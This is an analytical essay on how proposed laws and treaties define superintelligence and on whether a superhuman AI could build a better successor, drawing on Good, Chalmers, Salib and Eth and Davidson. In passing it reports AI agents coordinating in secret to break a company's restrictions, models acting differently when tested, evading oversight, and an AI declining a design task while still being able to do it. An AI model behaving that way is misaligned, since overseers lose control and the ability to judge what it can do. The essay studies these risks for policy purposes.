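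The differences between definitions are large enough to change whether a system counts as superintelligent. Suppose a regulator divides intellectual work into 100 domains and counts 30 or more as "a broad range".

| System | "Match or exceed", "a broad range" | "Exceeds", "most" |
|---|---|---|
| Far better than people at chess only | Not banned | Not banned |
| Better than people in 30 domains, worse in 70 | Banned | Not banned |
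| Exactly equal to people in all 100 | Banned | Not banned |
| Slightly better in 51, worse in 49 | Banned | Banned |
| Far better in all 100 | Banned | Banned |

Most definitions of AGI include a system that equals people in every domain, so the one-page summary's "match or exceed" wording would ban AGI too, under the name of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar announced their plan on the same day that OpenAI's Greg Brockman suggested Astra might come to be seen as the first AGI. If "match or exceed" became law, a company that claimed to have built AGI would come close to admitting a crime. Under the later wording, it could argue that its system matches people but doesn't exceed them.

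Even the narrower wording covers far more systems than the usual meaning of superintelligence does. It leaves out the words "greatly" and "virtually all" in Bostrom's 2014 definition, so a system that is slightly better than people in 51 of 100 domains and very bad in the other 49 would be illegal. Merging domains could also change whether a system is illegal, as in the five-domain example. If three of those 51 domains were merged into one, the system would be better than people in 49 of 98 domains, which is no longer "most".

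News reports can broaden the definition further by shortening it. The Los Angeles Times article describes the banned system as one that "exceeds human cognitive ability", without mentioning domains. That description arguably covers even a pocket calculator, because it exceeds human ability at arithmetic.

### Would the ban cover existing systems?

None of the three descriptions specifies which humans the AI has to beat. If the comparison is with typical adults, and a court judges the system on short tasks with easily checked answers, the best existing systems probably meet both the "broad range" and the "most domains" wording. If the comparison is with professionals who have weeks to finish a project, nobody has shown that any system meets either wording.

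Published test scores wouldn't settle the matter. GPT-5 got full marks in only two of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, and few people would call that a broad range, let alone most. But GPT-5 is now an old model, and the test's ceiling prevents it from showing that a system *exceeds* a well-educated adult.

The one-page summary also covers any system that "can easily be modified" to reach the threshold. Without this clause, a developer could evade the ban by leaving out one simple component. But modifications can greatly change what a system can do, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A developer could release a model that was legal when tested and later become criminally liable because someone else wrote better software for it, if a court considered that modification easy.

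A ban on development is harder to obey than a ban on deployment. A company can test a finished model before releasing it, but when training starts, the company doesn't know exactly what the model will be able to do. A developer that doesn't stop well short of the threshold might cross it without realising.

Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions. Unless the law limits what counts as deception, that criterion could cover software that nobody considers dangerous, such as a poker program that bluffs.

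In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' press releases support this. They describe AI creating new viruses, over 1,000 OpenAI agents coordinating in secret to break the company's restrictions, and AI automating research to build smarter AI. If the bill bans every system with a precursor to superintelligence, Schlangen is right that it would cover existing AI. However, Stan reports that the bill's section-by-section summary lists self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which sounds less drastic than a ban. Casar also said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems.

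The sponsors may intend the definition to cover some existing systems. Sanders argues that companies already admit they are losing control of their models. People who agree with him might accept a definition that includes some harmless systems to catch dangerous ones early. They would still have a reason to use a term other than "superintelligence" for the banned category, because many supporters of a ban on superintelligence may not expect it to apply to a chatbot.

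### Defining superintelligence by the danger it poses

The bill's other test, whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity, doesn't depend on a human baseline. British proposals use the same approach. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill defines the systems it covers by their ability to defeat or displace authorities. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents a separate proposal, which the campaign group worked on with the MP Alex Sobel, to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It applies the term superintelligence to AI that can compromise national security on its own, evade human oversight and "upend international stability".

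Definitions of this kind avoid most of the problems with comparing AI and people. They can be applied without deciding whether the baseline is a median accountant or a firm of 200, whether poetry counts, or how to divide mathematics into domains. The law is plainly meant to cover a system that can take over a country's power grid and resist being switched off, even if that system can't tell a joke. These definitions also cover groups, such as a swarm of 1,000 agents that could do great damage together even though each might be less capable than a good programmer.

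Some of the words are still vague. The one-page US summary refers to systems that could "undermine" a government, which might include one that spreads embarrassing rumours about ministers. The later press release drops that word. The British amendment is narrower in one respect, because "and" seems to require all three abilities. On that reading, a system that could compromise national security but couldn't escape human oversight would not qualify, although a government might well want to shut it down.

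How dangerous an AI is also depends on the rest of the world. Suppose an AI can break into every hospital network in a country because the hospitals all use software with the same flaw. Once they fix the flaw, the AI can't get in and is less able to disrupt the country. It may then no longer meet the definition, even though nobody has changed the AI. Such a definition is sensible if the aim is to prevent harm, but it is a poor measure of capability.

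The main drawback of a definition based on danger is that someone has to show the danger before the disaster happens. Investigators can't let an AI try to overthrow a government, so they rely on simulations and on tests of separate abilities, such as hacking or evading a shutdown. A failed attempt in a simulation is weak evidence of safety. Suppose an AI succeeds at a dangerous action once in every 10,000 attempts. It has a 97% chance of never succeeding in 300 tests, but if people then use it in a million similar situations, it will succeed about 100 times on average. A capable system might also behave differently if it could tell it was being tested.

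How much the definition matters depends on what the law does. The British amendment would let a government minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, as a last resort. By then there would probably be evidence that something was going wrong, though perhaps not enough time to act on it. A ban on development, however, has to apply before anybody has seen the system do anything. Regular government testing could help provide evidence earlier. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill sponsored by Josh Hawley, would have the Secretary of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI.

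### Limiting training instead

Laws can avoid judging capabilities altogether by limiting something easier to measure. The usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. A standard approximation for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer can work this out before training starts, which is the big advantage over a test of capability.

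The US bill uses this measure for the systems it would pause rather than ban. Stan reports that it defines "advanced AI" as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need the department's permission to build or sell such systems.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose much lower limits in their draft treaty. They describe superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", but nobody would have to judge whether a training run fits that description. Countries would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller ones without permission. The table applies both proposals to two published models,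 as if someone were about to train them, and to three invented ones.

| Model | Training operations | US bill | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ | No pause | No approval needed |
| 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² | No pause | Needs approval and monitoring |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10²⁴ | No pause | Prohibited |
| gpt-oss-120B | About 5 × 10²⁴ | No pause | Prohibited |
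| 100 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Paused | Prohibited |

The treaty's limits are deliberately strict. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. They also want to stop AI progress before AGI, because an AGI that could automate AI research might lead quickly to superintelligence. People could keep using existing models, including those too large to train under the treaty.

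Inspectors could check compliance without testing any model, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. Under the treaty, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use. That would be difficult, but more practical than asking rival governments to agree on whether a system was wiser than the best human brains.

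A compute limit still only roughly matches what the law is meant to restrict. It could prohibit a very large model for predicting the weather while allowing a small one that is good at designing viruses. It also doesn't account for changes after training, such as giving a model better tools or more time to think.

The limit becomes weaker as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ operations today, and better methods cut the requirement by two-thirds each year. After a little over four years, developers could build an equally dangerous model within the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore allow governments to change the limits. They would also restrict research into better methods if the research advances towards superintelligence.

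That restriction again requires a definition of superintelligence. A better memory makes a chatbot more useful to an office worker, and might also help an AI do its own research. An official deciding whether to allow work on memory would have to judge what superintelligence is and which discoveries would lead to it, which can't be done by counting chips. Officials would have to make that judgement far less often under the treaty than under the American ban, because most of the treaty's rules are about chips and training runs.

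### "Super intelligence" as an official name for AI

The day before Sanders and Casar presented their bill, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he had directed his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he said "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Used this way, the term covers AI in general, including spam filters and film recommendation software.

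Calling new chatbots "superintelligence" wouldn't change what a law prohibits if the law defines the term itself, since courts normally apply a law's own definition over the everyday meaning. It could cause more trouble for forecasts and treaties. A forecasting question that depends on the US government announcing "superintelligence" might resolve when an agency announces that it has bought one of these chatbots. Countries that use the word differently could also sign a treaty with different ideas of what they were agreeing to.

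The lack of an agreed definition has already made arguments harder to follow. Trump told the UN that "we will only encourage superintelligence", and Casar answered that experts warn superintelligence could kill countless people. If Trump just meant AI, part of their disagreement is about the word. But Trump also said he wouldn't rein AI in, while Casar wants to pause the most advanced systems, so they would disagree even if they used the word the same way.

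Two months later, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". He was warning about AI that improves itself and vastly outperforms the best humans, perhaps one "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* explained that he didn't mean Trump's new word for AI. AI that capable would be far above the threshold in the American bill, which a system could cross by being slightly better than people in most domains.

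## Does being far above humans imply being able to build a better successor?

Meta's Alexandr Wang warned about an AI that would both improve itself and vastly outperform the best humans. I. J. Good thought any machine so far above people could also build a better machine. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) quotes Good's prediction that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, so people would never need to invent anything else.

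### Good's argument in six steps

Chalmers adds a step that Good left unstated, that people designed the first such machine. The full argument is then:

1. The machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine far surpasses any person at designing machines.
4. So it can design a better machine than people can.
5. People designed the machine itself.
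6. So it can design a machine better than itself.

Step 3 follows only because step 1 uses the word "every". If the machine surpasses people at "virtually all" activities, as in Bostrom's 2014 definition, machine design may be one of the exceptions. A high average doesn't establish step 3 either. The system in the five-domain example averages 1.74 times the best human's performance but reaches only 0.6 times in AI research, so the best human researchers would still design better AI than it would.

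A defender of the weaker wording could reply that AI research depends on mathematics, programming and planning, so a system far above people at all three is unlikely to be bad at research. That is plausible, but no definition can guarantee that a system with those three abilities will also be good at research.

Some evidence suggests that being good at a task can differ from being good at building successors. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues) studies coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier researchers had used programming benchmark scores to choose which agents to develop further, assuming that the best programmers would lead to the best later versions. Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement. They propose a measure inspired by the clade, which in biology means an ancestor and all its descendants.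 If agent A scores 60 and its best descendant scores 62, while agent B scores 50 and its best descendant scores 75, B is the better one to develop. These agents weren't far above people, so we can't infer from this result what a superintelligence could build. But the two abilities differed even within programming, where we might expect them to be closest.

### Beating every designer but not the company

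Steps 4 and 5 use "people" in two senses. Good compares the machine with one person at a time, but an AI company has many specialists, records of past experiments and a large supply of chips. A machine could beat every individual designer and still be a worse designer than the company that built it. The scores below are invented.

| Designer | Quality of the best AI it can design |
|---|---|
| Best individual researcher, alone | 40 |
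| The AI system, alone | 70 |
| The company that built the system | 100 |

The system is the best AI the company could build, so its quality is 100. It is far better than any one person at designing AI, but the best machine it can design alone is much worse than the system.

If the company gives the system the existing code, the research notes and some chips, the system only has to improve a finished design. A single engineer with those resources can often make a small improvement, so a system better than any engineer probably could too. Whether it can build a better successor therefore depends on the test conditions, which Good's definition doesn't specify.

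With a higher human baseline, being far above humans would also imply being able to build a better successor. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform large organisations, so a system that met their definition could design better AI than its makers, as long as AI design wasn't one of the few exceptions they allow. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use an even higher baseline when they describe an intelligence explosion as leading to systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole". But those systems come at the end of a process that begins with human-level AI, which might not be able to do the work of a whole company.

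### Could copies do the company's work?

Unlike a person, an AI system can be copied, so a company with enough computing power can run 2,000 copies of it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient software reduce the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the money that pays for one copy today would pay for about 1,000 in five years and a million in ten. If investment in hardware also kept growing as it has, in ten years there could be about ten billion copies for every one running today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. Genewein and colleagues warn that these trends may not last and that more advanced systems may need much more computing power.

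Unlike new employees, copies of an AI system can start with what one copy has already learned about the company's software. But if one copy misses an error because of its training, a thousand copies may miss it too, whereas a company can hire people with different training. Extra copies also don't automatically provide the chips and time that large experiments need.

Speed could help as well. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose AIs take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, speed would become infinite after four years. Physical limits would prevent that, as Chalmers acknowledges, but speed could increase a great deal before reaching them.

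A faster copy isn't necessarily a better successor. Chalmers doesn't count greater speed as greater intelligence, and Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) likewise distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. Beings that all sped up together might not notice any change, because progress would seem to keep its normal pace. But a system that ran 1,000 times as fast could do 1,000 years of design work in one year, and might use the time to design something better in quality.

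A system that beats every individual designer could plausibly match the company that built it, given enough copies and speed. But this depends on computing costs and how well the copies work together, so it doesn't follow from Good's definition alone.

### Chalmers's argument for repeated improvement

Even if the first machine can design a better one, the same argument doesn't automatically apply to the second. The first machine designed the second, so step 5 is no longer true. For the process to continue, the second machine has to be a better designer than the first, which doesn't follow from both being better designers than people.

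Chalmers divides progress into three stages. The first, AI, is at least as intelligent as an average human. The second, AI+, is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third, AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on *extendible methods*. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve the method to make more intelligent systems. Having children isn't extendible, because people can't easily improve reproduction to produce more intelligent children. Simulating a human brain isn't clearly extendible either, since a perfect simulation is only as intelligent as the brain it copies. Machine learning probably is extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

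The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always leads to at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a system is 20% more intelligent than its maker, the best system it can design should be at least 20% more intelligent than the best its maker could design. If each generation is 20% more intelligent than the last, it takes 26 generations to reach 100 times the original intelligence.

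Chalmers then shows that the argument doesn't need intelligence as a whole. It needs only some ability G that is *self-amplifying*, such as programming. Let G(x) be how good system x is at programming, and G′(x) how good the best programmer that x can create is. Two conditions have to hold:

- People can create a system that is better at programming than they are, so G′(people) > G(people).
- Among the systems that follow, if a is better than b, then G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

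If people's ability is 100 and they build a system with an ability of 120, the conditions imply that this system can build one with at least 144, which can build one with at least 172.8. As long as each system uses its ability, programming skill keeps growing.

A system can get better at programming without becoming superintelligent, because its other abilities may not improve. Chalmers therefore adds a second ability, H, that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and assumes that a large enough increase in G always produces some increase in H. Without this link, repeated improvement might produce ever better programmers that still couldn't negotiate a treaty. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* takes the usual singularity hypothesis to be about *general* intelligence, so an explosion in programming ability alone wouldn't satisfy it.

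The proportionality thesis also depends on the unit. On a logarithmic scale, the scores of 100, 120 and 144 become about 2.000, 2.079 and 2.158. The AI is now 4.0% better than people, but the best system it can build is only 3.8% better than the best they can build, so the thesis fails even though the systems are the same. Chalmers recognises this problem and limits his argument to measures that roughly fit our ordinary idea of intelligence, but people may disagree about which measures those are, as they may about "far better".

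His evidence for the thesis is fairly thin. He points out that Alan Turing was only somewhat more talented than an average person, yet helped invent the computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable. But other people were building computers around the same time, and they all relied on earlier mathematics and engineering. The example shows that a little extra talent can matter a lot when a field is ready for a breakthrough, but not that this would continue for 26 generations.

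### What if the design method reaches its limit?

Suppose the best programmer that anyone can build with a certain method scores 130. People, who score 100, use the method to build a system that scores 120, and this system uses it to build one that scores 130. The last system is a better programmer than both people and the system that built it, but it can't build anything better than itself with the same method.

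Chalmers's proportionality thesis fails here, because the last system's greater ability doesn't let it create a proportionately better successor. His claim about extendible methods may still have been true earlier, since people did improve the method at first. If people had reached 130 without help, the problem would appear in step 4 of Good's argument. The machine could be a better designer by being faster or cheaper, but no designer could get more out of the method.

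When one method of improving a system reaches its limit, another may still produce more intelligence. Chalmers compares gradual improvement to always climbing uphill, which can leave a climber stuck on a small hill, but a good designer can see a higher one in the distance and jump to it. He also thinks dead ends are less likely because designers can change an intelligent system in many ways. This makes a permanent limit at the human level less plausible, but inventing a new method may take different skills from improving an old one. A system could be far better than people at most things, including adjusting its own training, and still be unable to find a new method. Diminishing returns could also stop progress before a method reached its limit.

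### Can a builder prove that its successor is safe?

Some mathematical results seem to limit self-improvement whatever method a machine uses. One involves trust, because a machine would have reason to check that any successor it builds would pursue the same goals. The reference page *Tiling agents* describes a repeating pattern in which each agent creates a similar or slightly better one. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied machines that build successors only if they can *prove* that the successors will act well.

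The difficulty comes from Löb's theorem. Let T be a set of logical rules and axioms that includes basic arithmetic. If T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can prove P. So if T proves only true statements, it can't prove "if T proves P, then P is true" for any false P, because it would then prove P too.

This causes trouble for a builder that reasons with T and wants its successor to use T too:

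1. The successor will act only when T proves that an action is safe.
2. The builder can't check every action in advance, so it wants a general guarantee that if T proves an action safe, the action is safe.
3. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this guarantee for a particular action, T also proves that the action is safe.
4. If T proved the guarantee for every possible action, it would therefore prove that every action was safe, even blowing up the laboratory.

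The builder could trust a successor that used *weaker* rules. If the builder's rules were T plus an axiom saying that everything T proves is true, the builder could trust a successor that used only T. But that successor would have to give its own successor even weaker rules. If each generation gave up one of ten extra axioms, none would be left after ten generations.

The obstacle only prevents the builder from proving the successor's safety in this way. It doesn't imply that the successor would be unsafe or less capable. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch basic results on when agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties over time. Such an agent could accept a successor that it considered very likely to behave well, without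 proving that it always would.

### Why Alexander ranks the builder above its successor

Alexander (2019) concludes in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* that if a builder knows certain things about its successor, the successor must rank below the builder on his measure of intelligence.

Unlike ordinary AI systems, his agents do nothing but list facts that they know, forever, and everything they know is true. He ranks the agents by the ordinals they can identify. Ordinals are numbers for putting things in order. After the finite ordinals (0, 1, 2, 3 and so on) comes ω, the first infinite ordinal, followed by ω + 1.

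A computer program can represent an ordinal. A program that prints nothing represents 0. If a program prints only programs that represent ordinals, it represents the smallest ordinal greater than all of theirs. For example, a program that prints programs for 0, 1 and 2 represents 3, and one that runs forever and prints a program for every finite ordinal represents ω. An agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals whose programs it recognises as valid.

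Suppose agent A knows that everything agent B knows is true, and also knows how to write programs that list what B knows. Alexander calls this "total endorsement". A can then outdo B:

1. A writes a program that prints every program B recognises as representing an ordinal.
2. A knows that B is right about all of them, so it knows that its own program represents an ordinal too.
3. By definition, this ordinal is greater than any that B can identify.
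4. A can therefore identify a greater ordinal than B can, so it has a higher intelligence score.

For example, if B recognises only the programs for 0 to 9, its score is 10. A's new program represents 10, which gives A a score of at least 11.

A builder normally knows its successor's code, and if it wants the successor to be intelligent, it would presumably make sure the successor doesn't believe mathematical falsehoods. Alexander argues that such a builder "totally endorses" its successor and is therefore more intelligent than the successor. He measures intelligence with ordinals, which can't keep decreasing forever, so there can't be an endless series of machines that each totally endorse the next. This result holds even for people who reject his measure. He concludes that an intelligence explosion isn't inevitable, though it may be possible.

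He also describes an exception in which two machines build a successor together, each keeping its part of the code secret from the other. Neither would know the complete code, so neither could use the argument to outrank the successor.

### Building by training and testing

Neither mathematical result applies to the way companies build AI today. In 1965, Good thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought. Modern developers can build a system without fully understanding how it works, by training it on large amounts of data, testing it and keeping it if it does well enough.

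Löb's theorem creates an obstacle only for builders that insist on proof. A company that tests a new model on 10,000 problems learns that it usually works, and may release it without proof that it always will. Alexander's result requires the builder to know that *everything* the successor knows is true. Companies have all their models' code and parameters but can't be sure of this, so they don't totally endorse the models they build.

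An AI that worked the same way could train 100 slightly different successors and choose the one with the best test results. The tests might be misleading, as Wang and colleagues' comparison of coding agents shows, and the chosen system might have dangerous goals that the tests didn't reveal. But that system could be more capable than its builder, even if the builder couldn't prove it. Evolution, an extreme example, produced human intelligence without understanding anything, though it took a very long time.

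### Could an AI refuse to build a successor?

An AI might be able to build a better successor and still not do it. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the new system might pursue different goals and destroy its maker, which could give an AI with its own goals the same reason to avoid building it that people have to avoid building superintelligence. Salib uses "fears" and "wants" only to describe how an AI behaves.

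In his main example, an AI that makes paper clips considers building a more capable version of itself. Giving the new system the same instructions might not be enough. If each system gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two systems will compete for metal.

Sharing a single score would remove that conflict, but training can still give the new system the wrong goal. Researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in a game that always had more chests than keys. When they later gave it more keys than chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although the extra keys were useless. Apparently, it had learned the goal of collecting keys. Similarly, the first paper clip AI might have learned the goal of bending metal, while its successor learned the goal of pouring molten metal into moulds. Judged by either system's goal, the other's work would then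 be a waste.

Salib considers two safer kinds of improvement. An AI could make exact copies of itself, but if its goal is to maximise the metal that *it* bends, the copies will compete with it. Groups can also behave in ways that their members didn't intend, as companies and governments often do. The AI could instead run the same program on faster hardware, which Salib considers relatively low-risk. He thinks people might still discover the project, particularly if the AI had to build a chip factory, and that running much faster could change the AI's goals. These objections seem weaker than his argument about training a new system. A developer could give the AI faster chips, and an AI that wanted paper clips to exist, whoever made them, would have little reason to compete with its copies.

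What an AI would do depends on whether it can improve itself, recognise the danger, and align a successor, meaning make it share the AI's goals. Salib examines every order in which these three abilities could appear.

| Order | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Improve, recognise danger, align | Some improvement, then a pause |
| Improve, align, recognise danger | No pause |
| Recognise danger, improve, align | A pause until it can align a successor |
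| Recognise danger, align, improve | A pause until it can do both |
| Align, recognise danger, improve | No pause once it can improve |
| Align, improve, recognise danger | No pause once it can improve |

He thinks the third order is the most likely, because recognising the danger seems easiest and alignment hardest. He therefore predicts that progress would pause at roughly the human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

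This ranking assumes that AI systems usually solve easier problems before harder ones. Salib supports this assumption by comparing successive versions of GPT, but uneven capabilities weaken it. A system could be excellent at AI research but poor at predicting its successor's goals, just as it could be excellent at mathematics but poor at remembering yesterday's conversation.

The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It* gives the opposite prediction. According to its page *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. The disagreement with Salib is partly about whether an AI could keep its goals while changing itself. In a reply on the Alignment Forum, Salib points out that an AI whose goals changed during self-improvement wouldn't want to change them back. He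 doubts that it could stop just before its goals changed unless it could examine its own workings closely.

The AI also may not get to decide whether to build a successor, since a company could order it to design one. People already build powerful AI despite believing it could be dangerous. Salib suggests competition may explain this, but thinks AIs might find it easier than people to cooperate and refuse. Chalmers also thinks lack of motivation is the thing most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion. But if the first AI+ strongly wanted to create better AIs, he thinks an explosion might be inevitable.

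If a system doesn't build a better successor, evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that it can't, because it may be avoiding the task. Most definitions of superintelligence are about what a system *can* do, so one that refused could still qualify.

### A narrow system that can build a better one

A system could build a better successor without being superintelligent, or even as intelligent as an average person. Bostrom's seed AI is an example, since it needs to be good only at coding and AI research. Chalmers agrees that repeated improvement could in principle start below the human level. In 2010 he mentioned Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machines", theoretical programs that improve themselves, but noted that nobody had built one and that the practical obstacles were large.

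A builder doesn't need all the abilities it gives its successor. The programmers who wrote the best chess engines couldn't beat them at chess. Chalmers therefore also considers the ability to create systems with H, which may depend more on programming than H itself does. An AI that was hopeless at diplomacy might still train a successor that excelled at it, if it had suitable data and a way to measure success.

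AI can also help build better systems without doing all of a researcher's work. Genewein and colleagues think it is plausible that AI systems are already improving the training data for later ones. A system that improves this data slightly isn't necessarily superintelligent, or even able to build a successor without people.

A system that scored 2.0 in AI research and 0.3 in the other four domains, where 1.0 is the best human's score, would average 0.64. It would meet almost no definition of superintelligence, and a law banning only systems that exceed people in most domains would allow it. But it would be a much better AI researcher than any person, so it might be more likely than the system that averages 1.74 to build a better successor.

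## How hard is the next improvement, and what do measurements of AI research show?

Knowing how far an AI system outperforms people doesn't let us predict how hard it will be to improve. The lead compares the system with a fixed group of humans, while the difficulty of the next improvement depends on which discoveries are left to make. Similarly, if a sprinter beats everyone at her school by three seconds, we can't use her schoolmates' times to work out whether she will get faster or has already run the fastest race of her life.

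The same applies to the narrow system that scored 2.0 in AI research. It might build a better successor, and that successor might build a better one, but each step could take much longer than the last.

### A model with one adjustable number

Suppose an AI system does all the research on its own software, using a fixed supply of chips, and its capability is the amount of research it can do in a given time. Researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so each doubling of capability takes k times as much research as the one before.

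If the first doubling takes one period of time, the second takes k/2 periods, because there is k times as much work and twice as much effort to do it. The nth doubling takes

(k/2)^(n − 1) periods.

| Doubling | Capability at the start | Time if k = 1.5 | Time if k = 2 | Time if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 0.56 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 5th | 16 | 0.32 | 1 | 5.1 |
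| 10th | 512 | 0.075 | 1 | 38.4 |

When k is 1.5, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. The times add up to a finite total:

1 + 0.75 + 0.5625 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4

In the model, the system doubles infinitely many times within four periods. No real system could do that, but the result means that progress keeps speeding up until something the model leaves out stops it.

When k is 3, the system also improves greatly, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The first nine doublings bring it to 512 times its starting level in about 75 periods, and the tenth takes about 38 more.

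When the two systems are both at 512, they are equally far above any human baseline, so they meet the same definitions of superintelligence. But the next doubling takes one of them 512 times as long as the other.

In both systems, every improvement is harder than the last. Progress speeds up if k is below 2 and slows down if k is above 2.

The values 1.5 and 3 come from an example in Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which one AI writes one research paper a month and the first doubling takes two papers. If the second doubling takes three papers, two AIs can write them in a month and a half, and the model's doublings come closer and closer together, approaching a limit eight months after the start. If the second doubling takes six papers, it lasts three months and the third lasts four and a half. Eth and Davidson call the first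 outcome a software intelligence explosion and the second a fizzle.

### Estimating the returns to research

Eth and Davidson describe the same trade-off with a number r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles in capability when the total research ever done on it doubles. The two numbers are related by

k = 2^(1/r),

so an r of 1 corresponds to a k of 2. Above 1, progress speeds up.

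| r | k | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 times |
| 0.63 | 3 | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 2 | The same |
| 1.71 | 1.5 | 0.75 times |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 times |
| 4 | 1.19 | 0.59 times |

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson use a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year on large problems. They estimate from the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States that research effort grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4, though they warn against putting much weight on it.

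Most of their other figures come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for allocating resources | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles of a standard kind | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to frontier AI. The estimate for it ranges widely, from 0.8 to 2.4, and Epoch AI measured research effort by counting researchers, regardless of their ability. The estimate is also about the computing needed to train a system, whereas the example with papers is about the computing needed to run one.

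Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures leave out. Better training methods combine with other gains, such as better software around the model, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. Counting new abilities, and not just old ones achieved with less computing power, might double it again. That gives a best guess of roughly 1 to 4. They lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware, because researchers made all this progress while their supply of computing power was growing.

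That range includes both steady and accelerating progress. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the system gains the same amount in every period. At 2, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the last. The adjustments also affect the estimate more than the measurements do, and they are mostly judgement. So I'd treat the estimate as a reason to take acceleration seriously rather than as evidence that it will happen.

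*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a later analysis, shows what goes into the returns.

 
The paper (2026) starts from a standard equation in the economics of growth:

rate of improvement = c × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, and the faster ideas get harder to find, the larger β is. On fixed hardware, AI that is twice as efficient supplies twice as much labour, so L grows in proportion to A. The rate of improvement is then proportional to A^(1 + λ − β), and growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β.

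In this equation, r is λ divided by β. Suppose β, which reflects how hard ideas are to find, is 0.6. If extra researchers never get in each other's way, λ is 1 and r is about 1.7, so progress accelerates. If a hundred times as many researchers get only ten times as much done, λ is 0.5 and r is about 0.8, so progress slows.

The equation also measures efficiency rather than intelligence. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but each researcher is no more intelligent than before. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this as something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

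### Limits that better thinking may not remove

AI research involves running experiments as well as thinking and programming, and experiments need chips and time. If a project spends 40% of its time on thinking and programming and 60% waiting for results, AI that cut the thinking and programming time to zero would make the project only about 1.7 times as fast (1/0.6).

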